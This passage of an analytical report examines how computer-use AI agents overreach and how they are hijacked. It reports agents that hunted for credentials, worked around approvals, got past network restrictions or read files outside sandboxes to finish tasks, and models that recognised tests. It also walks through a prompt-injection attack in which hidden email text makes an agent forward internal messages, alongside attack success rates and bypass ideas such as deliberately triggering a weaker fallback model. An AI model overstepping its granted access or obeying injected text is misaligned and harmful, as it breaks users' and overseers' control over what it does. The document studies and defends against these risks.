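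Most of this concerns users who want something harmful, rather than agents that exceed a harmless task. The pilots are still relevant because they show that good behaviour in one setting doesn't automatically carry over to another. A developer who has only seen a model behave well in conversation, or with narrow tools, has less reason to expect the same restraint when it controls a mouse and keyboard.

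### How much the tests can show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests designed to make agents fail. Anthropic removes the email and then counts how often the agent responds badly. AutoElicit goes further by changing the instruction until something goes wrong. This kind of search can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

This is a fair criticism of the percentages but a weaker one of the behaviour itself, because files often go missing, sessions expire and buttons stop working on real computers. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's attempts to get round restrictions in real work were most common when the model lacked the access it needed, or when a bug or an outage blocked the task. The tests reproduce these conditions. The monitoring figures, which are low, are a better guide than the tests to how often agents overreach in ordinary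 use.

Tests can also make agents look better than they are, if a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test. Anthropic reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, one from a test and one from real use, the model picked out the test 80% of the time. Anthropic also examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the figures for overreach, because an agent might behave more carefully in a test, or it might treat an artificial desktop as a puzzle and cheat more readily there than on a real one.

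Another difficulty is that AI models do much of the grading. Anthropic uses Claude models to read transcripts and flag bad behaviour, and it found that Mythos 5.1 graded a transcript slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written it. Anthropic also acknowledges that model-based classifiers often can't tell whether something in a complex computer-use task should count as cheating. BLIND-ACT compared its AI judges with human judges and found that the two agreed about 94% of the time. That level of agreement is reassuring for a rate of 81%, but it would be much less so for a rate of 4%, which a few wrong verdicts could double or halve.

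Many of the cases are easy to detect, however. A reviewer can check whether the "sent" folder contains an email the user never wrote, or whether there is a new repository. It is harder to judge whether the user would have minded. Someone who asks for a tag on a missing issue might be pleased that the agent created the issue. People buy these agents partly for their resourcefulness, and one that stops to ask about every small obstacle isn't much use. Outside customers who tried early versions of Opus 4.6 described it as surprisingly resourceful, only sometimes as a complaint.

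The better argument for asking is that the agent usually can't tell which kind of case it is in. The repository may be missing because nobody has created it yet, because the user typed the wrong name, or because a colleague deleted the project last week for a good reason. Asking delays the task by a minute, which is much less harm than a wrong guess can do in some of these cases.

### Overreach in the service of the user's own task

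The most important reply to this evidence is that none of these agents seems to have goals of its own. Anthropic has looked for hidden goals in each model and found no coherent ones. After a substantial investigation of Mythos Preview's worst incidents, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to do what the user had asked, by unwanted means. In a few training episodes, Mythos Preview got past network restrictions and onto the internet, but each time it used the access only to complete its task. When isolation failed and Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, it also used what it found for the task and left the rest of the system alone.

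This should ease fears of a power-seeking machine, but it gives much less support to the claim that a narrow task makes a bounded service. On Drexler's account, a system whose job ends when it delivers a result should have no use for extra access. Forwarding one email and tagging one issue are very narrow jobs, yet the agents in these examples looked for credentials, gave themselves more access and worked around people's approval, because in each case doing so helped finish the job.

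A bounded goal doesn't limit the means an agent uses, though it is easy to assume so because the goal does limit what counts as success and gives the agent a stopping point. Drexler saw that more was needed and wanted developers to penalize effects outside the task. In around half of Anthropic's computer-use environments, the training either rewarded such effects or allowed them. This was unintended, and happened because it is fairly easy to check automatically whether a task is finished, but much harder to check whether everything the agent did along the way was acceptable.

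Giving agents a better understanding of their limits won't necessarily prevent this either. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during overreaching or deceptive actions, it regularly found patterns that it associates with rule-breaking, security risk and concealment, even when the model's written reasoning gave no hint of them. This is evidence against the explanation that the agent simply didn't notice it was going too far. However, the methods are still imprecise, and the patterns don't prove that a model understands a rule as a person does.

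More capable models may overreach less often but do more damage when they do. A stronger agent knows more ways around a restriction that might stop a weaker one. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's reckless actions were uniquely rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of weaker models. The company advised outside users not to deploy the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

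The agents' overreach is easier to anticipate because they stick to the user's task. It tends to occur when something blocks the task and the agent has access to something else that would unblock it. An agent downloading a phone bill has no reason to cancel the phone contract or read the tax records, but if the phone company's session has expired, it has a reason to try the passwords saved for other sites, or to request a password reset and open the employee's email to complete it.

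## How text on the screen can replace the assigned task

An agent that sticks to its user's task is fairly predictable, even when it goes too far. It becomes much less predictable if a stranger can give it a different task, and anyone who can put text on its screen may be able to do that. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. OpenAI describes this as a new threat to the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, because the attacker targets the agent itself and doesn't have to trick a person or exploit a flaw in the browser.

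### Instructions and data in the same picture

The agent gets its instruction from the user, but other people write much of what it observes, including web pages, adverts, emails and file names. Screenshots can also stay in the agent's history, so text that was on the screen for one step may influence many later steps.

Programmers faced a similar problem with databases. If a program pastes a customer's name into a database command, a customer can enter a "name" that contains another command. The usual solution is to send the command and the name separately, so the database never runs anything in the name. Language models have no equivalent separation. The harness can label a screenshot as data, but the label is just more input, and only training makes the model treat the screenshot that way.

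The agent can't ignore every instruction it sees, because it needs many of them. A form may require dates in a certain format, and a phone company may tell customers on its website to look for old bills under another tab. Some users also ask the agent to follow another person's instructions, such as whatever the manager requested in the latest email. The agent therefore has to judge who wrote each instruction and whether the user would want it followed.

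Screenshots make it harder to tell who wrote the text on the screen. A web page can display a picture of a system warning that looks exactly like a real one, and a customer's comment may sit next to the site's own text. A desktop also shows things unrelated to the task. For example, a screenshot may include a notification with the first few words of a new message, which could come from anyone who has the user's address.

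### From an email to an action

Suppose that, in the phone-bill task, the phone company emails a one-time code before showing the bill. An attack could go like this:

1. An attacker emails the employee a message with hidden text addressed to any AI agent that reads it. The text asks for the last month of internal messages to go to an outside address, an example that Anthropic uses.
2. The agent opens the inbox to find the code. It opens the attacker's email, and the text reaches the model.
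3. The model mistakes the request for part of its job and replies with the clicks and typing needed to forward the messages.
4. The harness carries out these actions like any others. The mail program sends the messages because the employee is signed in.
5. The agent finds the code, downloads the bill and attaches it to the form. It then tells the employee that the job is done.

The agent has become a confused deputy, using the employee's authority to carry out a stranger's instructions. The employee gets what they asked for, so they may have no reason to check the "sent" folder. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the employee. As Anthropic points out, someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows the instructions in it.

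### The same text and two narrow tools

The employee's narrow instruction did not limit the damage. If s is the state of the computer when the agent reads the injected text, the attacker can aim for any state in Rₖ(s) that the agent can bring about. The definition of Rₖ(s) doesn't include the user's instruction.

Suppose the same text reaches the agent that has only the two narrow tools for fetching and attaching bills. The attacker might put the text in a free-text field on the bill. The model may be just as easy to fool, but it can't forward an email, and the worst it can do is attach the wrong bills.

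The expected loss from one attempted attack is at most p × L, where p is the chance that the attack succeeds and L is the largest loss the agent could cause. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against the agent with two tools, and a claim with the wrong bills costs $20 to sort out. The expected loss is then at most $10 per attempt. If only 0.07% of attacks succeed against a desktop agent, but leaked messages could cost the company $50,000, the expected loss is at most $35 per attempt. The agent with two tools would be safer to use, even though attacks are over 700 times more likely to succeed against it.

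A narrow task reduces the number of attacks an agent encounters. An agent that only visits the phone company's site reads less text from strangers than one that summarises an inbox. But the phone company agent may need pages that nobody planned for, such as an inbox.

Even a single narrow tool can be used to steal documents if it can send any file to any address. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. In an earlier post about its browser extension, Anthropic noted that attackers can exploit the many things a browser agent can do, such as opening addresses, filling in forms and downloading files.

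### Rates for computer use and browser use

Anthropic published separate rates for computer use and browser use in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. For computer use, an automated attacker called Shade, built by the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Shade refines its attacks according to how models respond, and its developers had also optimised it on the test scenarios.

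The browser test had 110 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. Professional testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on newer ones.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. Every model reasoned before acting. Probes are classifiers that check what the agent reads, and auto mode adds another classifier that checks what the agent is about to do.

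| Model | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, with probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0.28% (2 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
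| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 1.93% (5 of 14) | 6.04% (18 of 110) | 0.09% (1 of 110) |

A model's rank can change between the two tests. Sonnet 5 did best in the browser without safeguards but was one of the two weaker models in computer use. The tests used different attacks, so the table doesn't show that browsers are more dangerous than desktops.

Reasoning seems to protect some models. Without it, Opus 5's rate in computer use was 3.57%, about 20 times its rate with reasoning. In July, Anthropic had reported 0.39% for Opus 5 without reasoning, but Gray Swan later found that reasoning had been left on by mistake in those runs. Cutting an agent's reasoning to save computation may therefore make the agent easier to hijack.

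Gray Swan also runs a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks, which lets it compare models from different companies. People wrote the 1,804 attacks for public competitions, and each worked on many models. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5.1 used a graphical interface, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time. The rate was 0.3% when the model wrote code and 0.0% when it used tools. Across all three settings it was 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards designed to stop prompt injection, while the other models may have had some.

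Newer models generally resist injection better. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reported. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) indicates that the company's small, cheap model also improved in October. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly more robust" to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rates. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 models rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content.

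The improvement during 2026 has been large. In February, VentureBeat reported, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic's current test has 14 scenarios, and Fable 5.1 failed in two of them. The attacks may have changed since February, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

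### How a low rate adds up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Fable 5.1 in computer use, p is about 0.0007. If a thousand agents with this rate each read one attack, the formula gives about a 50% chance that at least one follows it. With a million agents, the attacker could expect about 700 successes, so a rate that looks negligible to one user can still be profitable for an attacker who sends email in bulk.

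Real attempts aren't independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for strong attacks on an older model. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. With p = 0.047, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred.

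The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. All five of Shade's successes against Opus 5 in computer use, with reasoning on, came in one scenario, where it succeeded in 5 of 200 attempts (2.5%). It had no successes in the other 13 scenarios. Repeating an attack therefore helps less than the formula suggests against a strong set-up, and considerably more when the attacker has found a weak one.

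Anthropic thinks its test conditions favour the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. But an attacker can practise privately on a publicly available model before sending anything. The practice set-up needn't match the target's exactly, since Gray Swan trained its coding attacker against earlier Claude models and the attacks still worked on later ones.

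A human clerk may well fall for fraudulent emails more than 0.07% of the time, but an attacker can't rehearse on an exact copy of the clerk, and a message that fools one clerk won't necessarily fool the next. Thousands of offices may use the same model, so a message that fools it in one office could fool it in the others.

A stronger attacker can also raise the rates sharply. Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade for coding, with more training and more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5's rate, with reasoning and without probes, rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic calls this a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. The low rates for computer use come from tests that didn't use this stronger attacker.

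### Three benchmarks from 2025

Older benchmarks found much higher rates, though they tested models now well out of date. VPI-Bench had 306 cases across five online platforms, each with the injected instruction visible on the page. On some platforms, attackers deceived computer-use agents up to 51% of the time and browser agents up to 100%. Warnings in the system prompt helped only a little.

OS-Harm tested agents on 150 tasks in OSWorld's applications, divided between deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and the model's own mistakes. The agents were fairly vulnerable to the prompt injections. These were fixed texts that didn't adapt to the model, so the results are a low estimate of what a determined attacker could have achieved at the time.

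RiOSWorld's 492 tasks covered a wider range of dangers, including pop-ups, phishing sites and harmful requests from users. The benchmark recorded separately whether an agent set out to do something risky and whether it succeeded. This distinction is useful for injection too. An agent that follows the attacker's instruction but can't find the right button has still accepted the wrong task, and a more skilled model with the same judgement would do more harm.

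### Training, probes and classifiers

Developers train models to recognise injected instructions and continue with the user's task. This training changes the model itself, so it applies wherever the model runs, but it only makes the model less likely to obey the attacker.

When a probe flags something that looks like an injected instruction, the harness can prompt the model to check where the instruction came from, or to ask the user, before acting on it. In auto mode, now the default in Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier also examines the model's next action and can block it. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both checks separately, because the probe covers what the model reads and the classifier covers what it does.

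The checks can reduce successful attacks more than a better model does. In the earlier post on its browser extension, Anthropic tested an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment and could combine known techniques. The attacker's success rate was 13.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5 alone. With improved safeguards, the rates fell to 1.9% and 1.4%. But the probes made no difference to Fable 5.1 in the computer-use test, where both successful attacks may have been of a kind that probes don't detect.

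A safeguard against misuse can make an agent more vulnerable to attack. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving hacking, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8, which has fewer dangerous skills but is easier to fool. Anthropic found that 20 of the 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 worked on Opus 4.8 after such a switch, as did every successful attack in the coding test with the stronger attacker. An attacker might be able to trigger the switch on purpose by including text about hacking in the page, although Anthropic doesn't report anyone doing so.

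After no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser with auto mode on, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. The result is impressive, and Fable 5.1 later matched it. But the 110 scenarios in the later test weren't a random sample of what agents encounter, and the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, without the chance to adapt them to auto mode. Even if the sample had been random, a zero would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

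Some attacks also contain no instruction for a probe to detect. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a plumber's invoice, and someone has altered the account number on it. The agent opens the right document and makes the requested payment to the wrong person. Committing the agent to a plan before it reads the screen can keep an attacker from adding steps, but it doesn't prevent this attack, which only changes the account number used in an existing step.

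## Limiting the machine, the accounts and the tools

Training and classifiers make an agent less likely to obey an attacker, but they don't change what the agent can reach when an attack works. Developers can limit that reach before the agent starts by giving it a separate computer, an account with fewer permissions or a short list of allowed sites, by keeping passwords away from it, or by replacing screen control with narrow tools. These limits apply equally whether the agent is following an attacker's instruction, overreaching or misclicking, because they don't depend on why it acts.

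### Advice that developers may ignore

Anthropic advises developers to run computer use in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, to keep login details away from the model, and to limit internet access to an allowlist of domains. OpenAI likewise recommends using an isolated browser or container "whenever possible", and an allowlist of domains and actions.

For developers who build their own harness, this is only advice. The model sends its actions to the developer's application, which carries them out wherever the developer runs it. The model works just as well on a laptop full of personal files. By default, Anthropic does turn on a classifier that scans screenshots for injected instructions, and a developer has to contact the company to turn it off. The classifier makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the safeguards that limit the damage are optional.

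### A separate machine

A dedicated virtual machine puts the owner's files, open sessions, programs and settings out of the agent's reach. An agent that deletes every document there deletes only the copies someone gave it, and the developer can restore the machine from a saved image. But the virtual machine doesn't limit what the agent can do outside it. If the machine has a network connection and the agent signs in to the phone company, the agent can cancel the phone contract as easily as it could from the employee's laptop.

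An agent can also gain some of its owner's authority without the owner noticing. When developers automate a browser on their own computer, OpenAI advises them to start it with no environment variables, the settings that a program inherits from whatever launched it. Programmers often keep API keys there. OpenAI also suggests disabling browser extensions and access to local files where possible.

The main drawback of a separate machine is inconvenience. Someone has to copy files in, copy results out and sign in to each site again, and the phone company may demand extra proof of identity from a customer on an unfamiliar computer. A personal desktop already has the files and logins, which is probably a large part of why the products moved there during 2026.

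Isolation has also failed in testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic also reported file access outside a sandbox. Neither case mainly involved an agent operating a graphical interface.

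They are still relevant to anyone who relies on a virtual machine, because a newer model may get past a boundary that held against an older one. An escape does less harm if the agent gains little from it. For example, the developer can run the network filter on a different computer from the one that hosts the agent, and keep passwords off both.

### Accounts and passwords

An agent can also have its own accounts, such as a login on a shared computer that opens only one folder, or an account in the expenses system that can attach documents to claims but not submit or delete them. The system then refuses anything else, whatever the agent clicks, and records the agent's changes under the agent's account. The agent also gets its own row in the access matrix.

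Many services don't offer such accounts. A phone company may well give each customer a single login that can do everything. Where a service does offer them, the employer may have to pay for an extra user, and somebody has to choose the permissions, correct them when the agent gets stuck and remove them when the job ends. Zhu and Cai treat permissions that outlast a task as a different kind of risk from memory that outlasts it. They want conditions for renewing a long-running agent's permissions and a way to revoke them.

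Keeping stored credentials off the machine further limits what the agent can do. Without a saved password or an open session, the agent can still read public pages and fill in public forms. It can compare phone tariffs but can't fetch the employee's bill. The employee could sign in by hand for one task, but then the agent has access to the whole phone account until the session ends.

Withholding the password itself still helps, because the agent then can't type it into a fake login page or try it on another site. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), from Google's Chrome security team, explains that the model controlling the browser's agent has no direct access to stored passwords. Chrome's password manager signs in instead, once the user agrees. An attacker who hijacks the agent afterwards can't steal the password but can use the signed-in session.

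### Lists of sites and programs

For the phone bill, an allowlist might contain only the phone company and the expenses system. It would block the bank, the employee's webmail and most of the pages where a stranger could plant instructions, but the agent could still do anything those two sites allow.

The strength of a list depends on which software enforces it. A network filter can usually read only a site's name, because encryption hides the rest of the address and the contents of the page. It therefore can't distinguish a page of old bills from one that cancels the contract. The browser has the full address, but "Download bill" and "Submit payment" may be on the same page, at the same address. A list that exists only in the agent's instructions is the weakest, because the agent can disobey it.

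Strict lists also break websites. The phone company may load its login form from one domain, its payment page from another and the code behind its buttons from a third. If the list leaves one out, a button may do nothing. Buttons that don't work are one of the obstacles that led Claude Opus 4.6 to look for workarounds.

A list of allowed applications limits an agent on a desktop in much the same way. An agent that can open only a browser and a document viewer has no terminal and can't change the system's settings. An agent can still do whatever the listed programs can do, and a spreadsheet program can usually run macros. For work that stays on web pages, Anthropic suggests using its separate browser tool, which doesn't need a desktop.

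The strictest network limit is to disconnect the machine. An agent with no connection can still rename ten thousand photographs or tidy a spreadsheet, but it can't send them to anyone. A milder limit is a cap on uploads, which would stop the agent from sending out the photographs but not a password, since a password is only a dozen or so characters long.

### How Chrome limits an agent to a task

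A fixed list is a problem when nobody knows in advance which sites a task will need. In December 2025, Google described a design for Chrome that builds the list as the agent works.

It starts from an existing rule. An origin is, roughly, a site's address without the part that identifies a particular page, and browsers prevent a page from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An agent can get around this, because it can read a message on one site and type it into another. In Google's design, each session therefore has two sets of origins:

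- On read-only origins, the agent can see the content but can't click or type.
- On read-writable origins, it can do both.

A separate program, called a gating function, decides which origins are relevant to the task. It must approve each new origin before the browser opens a page there. The gating function doesn't receive the content of web pages, so an attacker can't influence it directly by writing on a page. If a page contains a frame from an unrelated origin, such as an advert, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model. When the model writes an address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an invented one could carry private data to whoever runs the site.

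Suppose the agent may read five sites and act on two of them. It can copy data from any of the five into either of the two, which makes 5 × 2 − 2 = 8 routes between different sites. An ordinary browser with 40 signed-in sites has 40 × 39 = 1,560 such routes. These limits remove nearly all the routes by which a hijacked agent could leak data, though an attacker may need only one of the remaining eight.

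According to Parker, the first version tracked only the read-writable set, and Google expected to adjust the gating function after seeing its effect on real tasks. The agent keeps getting stuck if the function approves too little, but the list hardly limits the agent if the function approves too much. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of these boundaries.

### What one allowed site contains

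Some allowed sites are nearly as broad as a desktop. An employer that allows google.com and everything under it has allowed email, file storage and payments. Allowing individual origins is a narrower limit, because Google's mail and file storage have different addresses and so count as separate origins. But access to the mail origin alone lets an agent read years of messages, write to anyone and set up a rule that forwards new mail to a stranger.

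The bound on harm from earlier, K × d, shows why removing sites can do less than it seems to. Let dᵢ be the largest loss that one action on site i could cause. If A is the set of sites on which the agent may act, then

d = the largest dᵢ for any site i in A.

Suppose the worst single action costs $10 on the library's site, $1,000 on the phone company's and $50,000 in the company's email. Cutting the list from 40 sites to these three leaves d, the largest loss one action can cause, at $50,000 or more. It falls to $1,000 only if email is removed too. A shorter list makes an accident or an attack less likely, since the agent sees fewer pages, but d depends on the most dangerous site left.

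An attacker can also use an allowed site to receive stolen data. If the agent may edit documents on a file-sharing site, a stranger can share a document with the employee that contains an instruction to paste the salary list into it. The data never leaves the site, so neither an allowlist nor Chrome's sets would stop the theft.

On some sites, an agent can switch to another user's permissions. ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage staff requests and IT problems, has a feature that lets an administrator act as another user. In tests by Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, a browser agent could use this feature in two clicks, by opening the user menu and selecting the other person. Giving the agent an account without administrator rights would have prevented this, but restricting it to a list of domains would not.

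Through a website, an agent can also get things done that no computer can do. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can post a job, choose an applicant and release the payment. A study they cite counted 303 jobs on it and attributed 99 to software channels. Some jobs on the site involved impersonating people or getting round identity checks. An agent that can't pass an identity check could pay someone there to do it.

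### Replacing the screen

Narrow tools, such as the two for fetching and attaching bills, give the agent no access to the rest of the site. They may also make prompt injection less likely to succeed, since Gray Swan's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded less often with tools than through a graphical interface.

The drawback is that somebody has to write each function, and the phone company has to offer an API for the function to call. If the task needs a function that nobody has supplied, the agent has to stop.

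A developer can also let the agent keep the mouse and keyboard but limit what the software can do. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built four small applications for jobs such as moving through a simulated building or marking objects in a video. One general agent operated all four through screenshots, clicks and typing, and won prizes in four competitions. In the navigation application, it could move, turn, look around and finish. Aggarwal and Welleck wanted to show how versatile such agents are, but their set-up also shows that a general agent can do useful work on a screen with only a few functions.

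### How often narrow tools are enough

Bechard and colleagues, who work at ServiceNow, ran one of the larger comparisons, using 729 office tasks on three platforms: ServiceNow, the software-development site GitLab, and ERPNext, a program for running a business. Each model used ready-made tools that other people had published for each platform, operated a browser, or wrote terminal commands that called the platform's API directly. The table shows how many tasks each model completed with each method and the average cost per task.

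| Model | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The models completed only about half as many tasks with the tools as in the browser, mainly because the tools lacked functions they needed. In one task, the agent had to order an iPad. It found the iPad in the catalogue but had no function for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket and failed the task.

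The number of tools didn't predict success. No model completed more than 18.5% of the tasks on ServiceNow, which had 83 tools, while every model completed more than half on ERPNext, which had only seven. The difference is that ERPNext's tools could create, read, change or delete any type of record, while ServiceNow's each did one particular thing. When Bechard and colleagues supplied a single general tool that could make any API call, it closed nearly the whole gap. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to limit an agent, because the tools that worked best were hardly narrow.

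Other studies also find that missing functions are the main problem. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave agents 440 tasks across 18 desktop applications. Some agents used only the screen, and others used a command-line interface (CLI), here a set of ready-made commands for each application. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2%. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the tests checked. In a sample of the best command agent's failures, about 94% came from missing or faulty commands.

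After the researchers added the missing commands, the success rate rose to 69.3%, ten points above the rate with the screen. This is an upper limit, because they used the tests' own checks to decide what to add. Even before this change, the best command agent took about three minutes per task, compared with nearly eight for the best screen agent. *MCPWorld* (2025), an older benchmark, compares the screen with tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. It reports success rates of 70.65% with the screen alone, 53.23% with tools alone and 75.12% with both. Gaps in the tools accounted for nearly half of the failures with tools alone.

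When the tools and the screen offer the same functions, the gap in a model's scores between them is small. Aggarwal and Welleck had one model use each of their four applications both through the screen and through text commands. Its two scores were within four points of each other on every job, and the screen score was slightly higher on two.

Some comparisons favour commands much more strongly. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents with API access outperformed agents with only a browser. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), phone agents that typed commands beat those that tapped the screen by 27 to 47 percentage points. But the study's 45 tasks were chosen to suit commands, and the screen agents ran on small models while the best command agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

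None of this makes commands a safe alternative to the screen. The terminal agents that Bechard and colleagues tested did well because they could make any call the platform allowed. Even the command agents in the 440-task study had a shell, and Zhou and colleagues relied on instructions to keep them to the ready-made commands.

Success rates also leave out most of what matters for safety. Bechard and colleagues checked mainly whether the agents had made the requested change. In a separate audit of the agents' requests, they found that unintended changes were rare with both the browser and the terminal. But they acknowledge that measuring the severity of failures would require tests for unrequested changes.

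### Using the screen only where it is needed

Developers can combine tools with screen control and use the screen only for software that has no suitable tool, much as OpenAI and GitHub suggest. This seems sensible, but if the agent has both, preferring one doesn't reduce what it can access.

Agents don't always follow such a preference. Bechard and colleagues gave some agents both a terminal and a browser, and told them to prefer the terminal for working with data. On ServiceNow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made 82% of its tool calls through the browser. It took 30 to 50 browser actions to filter a list, which the terminal agent could do in a few API calls. Across all three platforms, it completed 72.0% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with the terminal alone. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with both, at 81.4%, so a stronger model may choose more sensibly.

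Zhu and Cai recommend using structured calls where they are adequate and the screen where they aren't, and applying the same rules to both. For the phone bill, the harness could give the agent a browser that opens only the phone company's site and a tool that attaches files to the expenses claim. The agent could still change the phone contract, but it couldn't submit or delete a claim, because the tool would be its only way into the expenses system.

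This takes more work than giving the agent a desktop, because somebody has to find out which services have an API and write the rules. But the work protects every later run of the same task.

### Whether buyers will accept narrower agents

Drexler thought people would choose specialised services on their merits. He saw no compelling reason to build a general agent, since a collection of these services could do anything the agent could.

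The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI, in Gwern's sense, only gives information or advice, which a person then acts on. Gwern argues that relying on a person makes the system slower and more expensive than a rival that acts on its own. Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to compute, which data to look for and which experiments to try. Companies that start with tools will therefore face pressure to turn them into agents.

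Gwern's and Drexler's positions overlap more than they seem to. Gwern's argument is about whether the AI acts by itself, and Drexler accepts that many services do. An agent that fetches and attaches phone bills without supervision satisfies Gwern's buyers, even if it has only two functions. But a version of Gwern's argument also applies to narrow agents. Whenever an agent lacks a needed function, a person has to finish the job, so a company will prefer an agent that can finish without help.

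The comparison on office platforms mostly supports Gwern. The ready-made tools were cheap per attempt, as Drexler would expect, but many attempts failed. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives a rough cost per completed task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this is about $1.55 with the tools, $4.56 with the browser and $0.77 with the terminal. The tools cost less than the browser, but the terminal, which had the fewest restrictions on what it could express, cost the least. These figures leave out the time a person loses when a task fails.

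Computer-use agents also rely less on specialised parts than they used to. Aggarwal and Welleck write that two years ago many agents needed a separate model to locate buttons on the screen. Now the model that writes code and solves mathematics problems also writes the coordinates of its clicks. Aggarwal and Welleck expect the same change in robots.

However, missing functions are getting easier to write, which strengthens the case for narrow tools. Bechard and colleagues let a terminal agent keep notes on procedures that had worked. On ServiceNow and ERPNext, the notes grew quickly over the first third of the tasks and then levelled off, and on ServiceNow they cut the average cost by 43.7%. Each procedure was typically a single API call. A company could let an agent work out such procedures on a test system, have a programmer turn them into fixed functions, and give the everyday agent only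 those functions. This is close to Drexler's idea of a service that develops other services. The levelling off is encouraging, but benchmark tasks repeat a limited number of types, and real office work is probably less predictable.

Buyers can also get a general interface without general authority. The platform checks every API call against the permissions of the account that makes it, so an agent with a terminal and a key that allows only two operations can change no more on that platform than an agent with two narrow tools for those operations. The employee who wants a phone bill gains nothing from the agent's power to cancel the contract, so competition doesn't obviously favour agents that have it. Competition does favour agents that take less work to set up. Giving an agent an existing login takes no work, whereas someone has to choose its permissions, and each one left out may stop the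 agent halfway through a task.

Narrow agents therefore seem most likely to succeed where a company does the same job thousands of times and mistakes are expensive, because the cost of building the tools is spread over many runs. A person who wants an agent to handle one refund is unlikely to wait for someone to write a refund function when the agent can already use the browser.

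## Checking each action before it takes effect

A person who lets an agent use the browser to handle a refund can still check its actions. Every click and keystroke passes through the harness, which can hold each one until a person approves it or software checks it against written rules. The harness can also restrict the agent to a plan made before it read anything a stranger could have written.

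### When the agent asks

Before OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly serious, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

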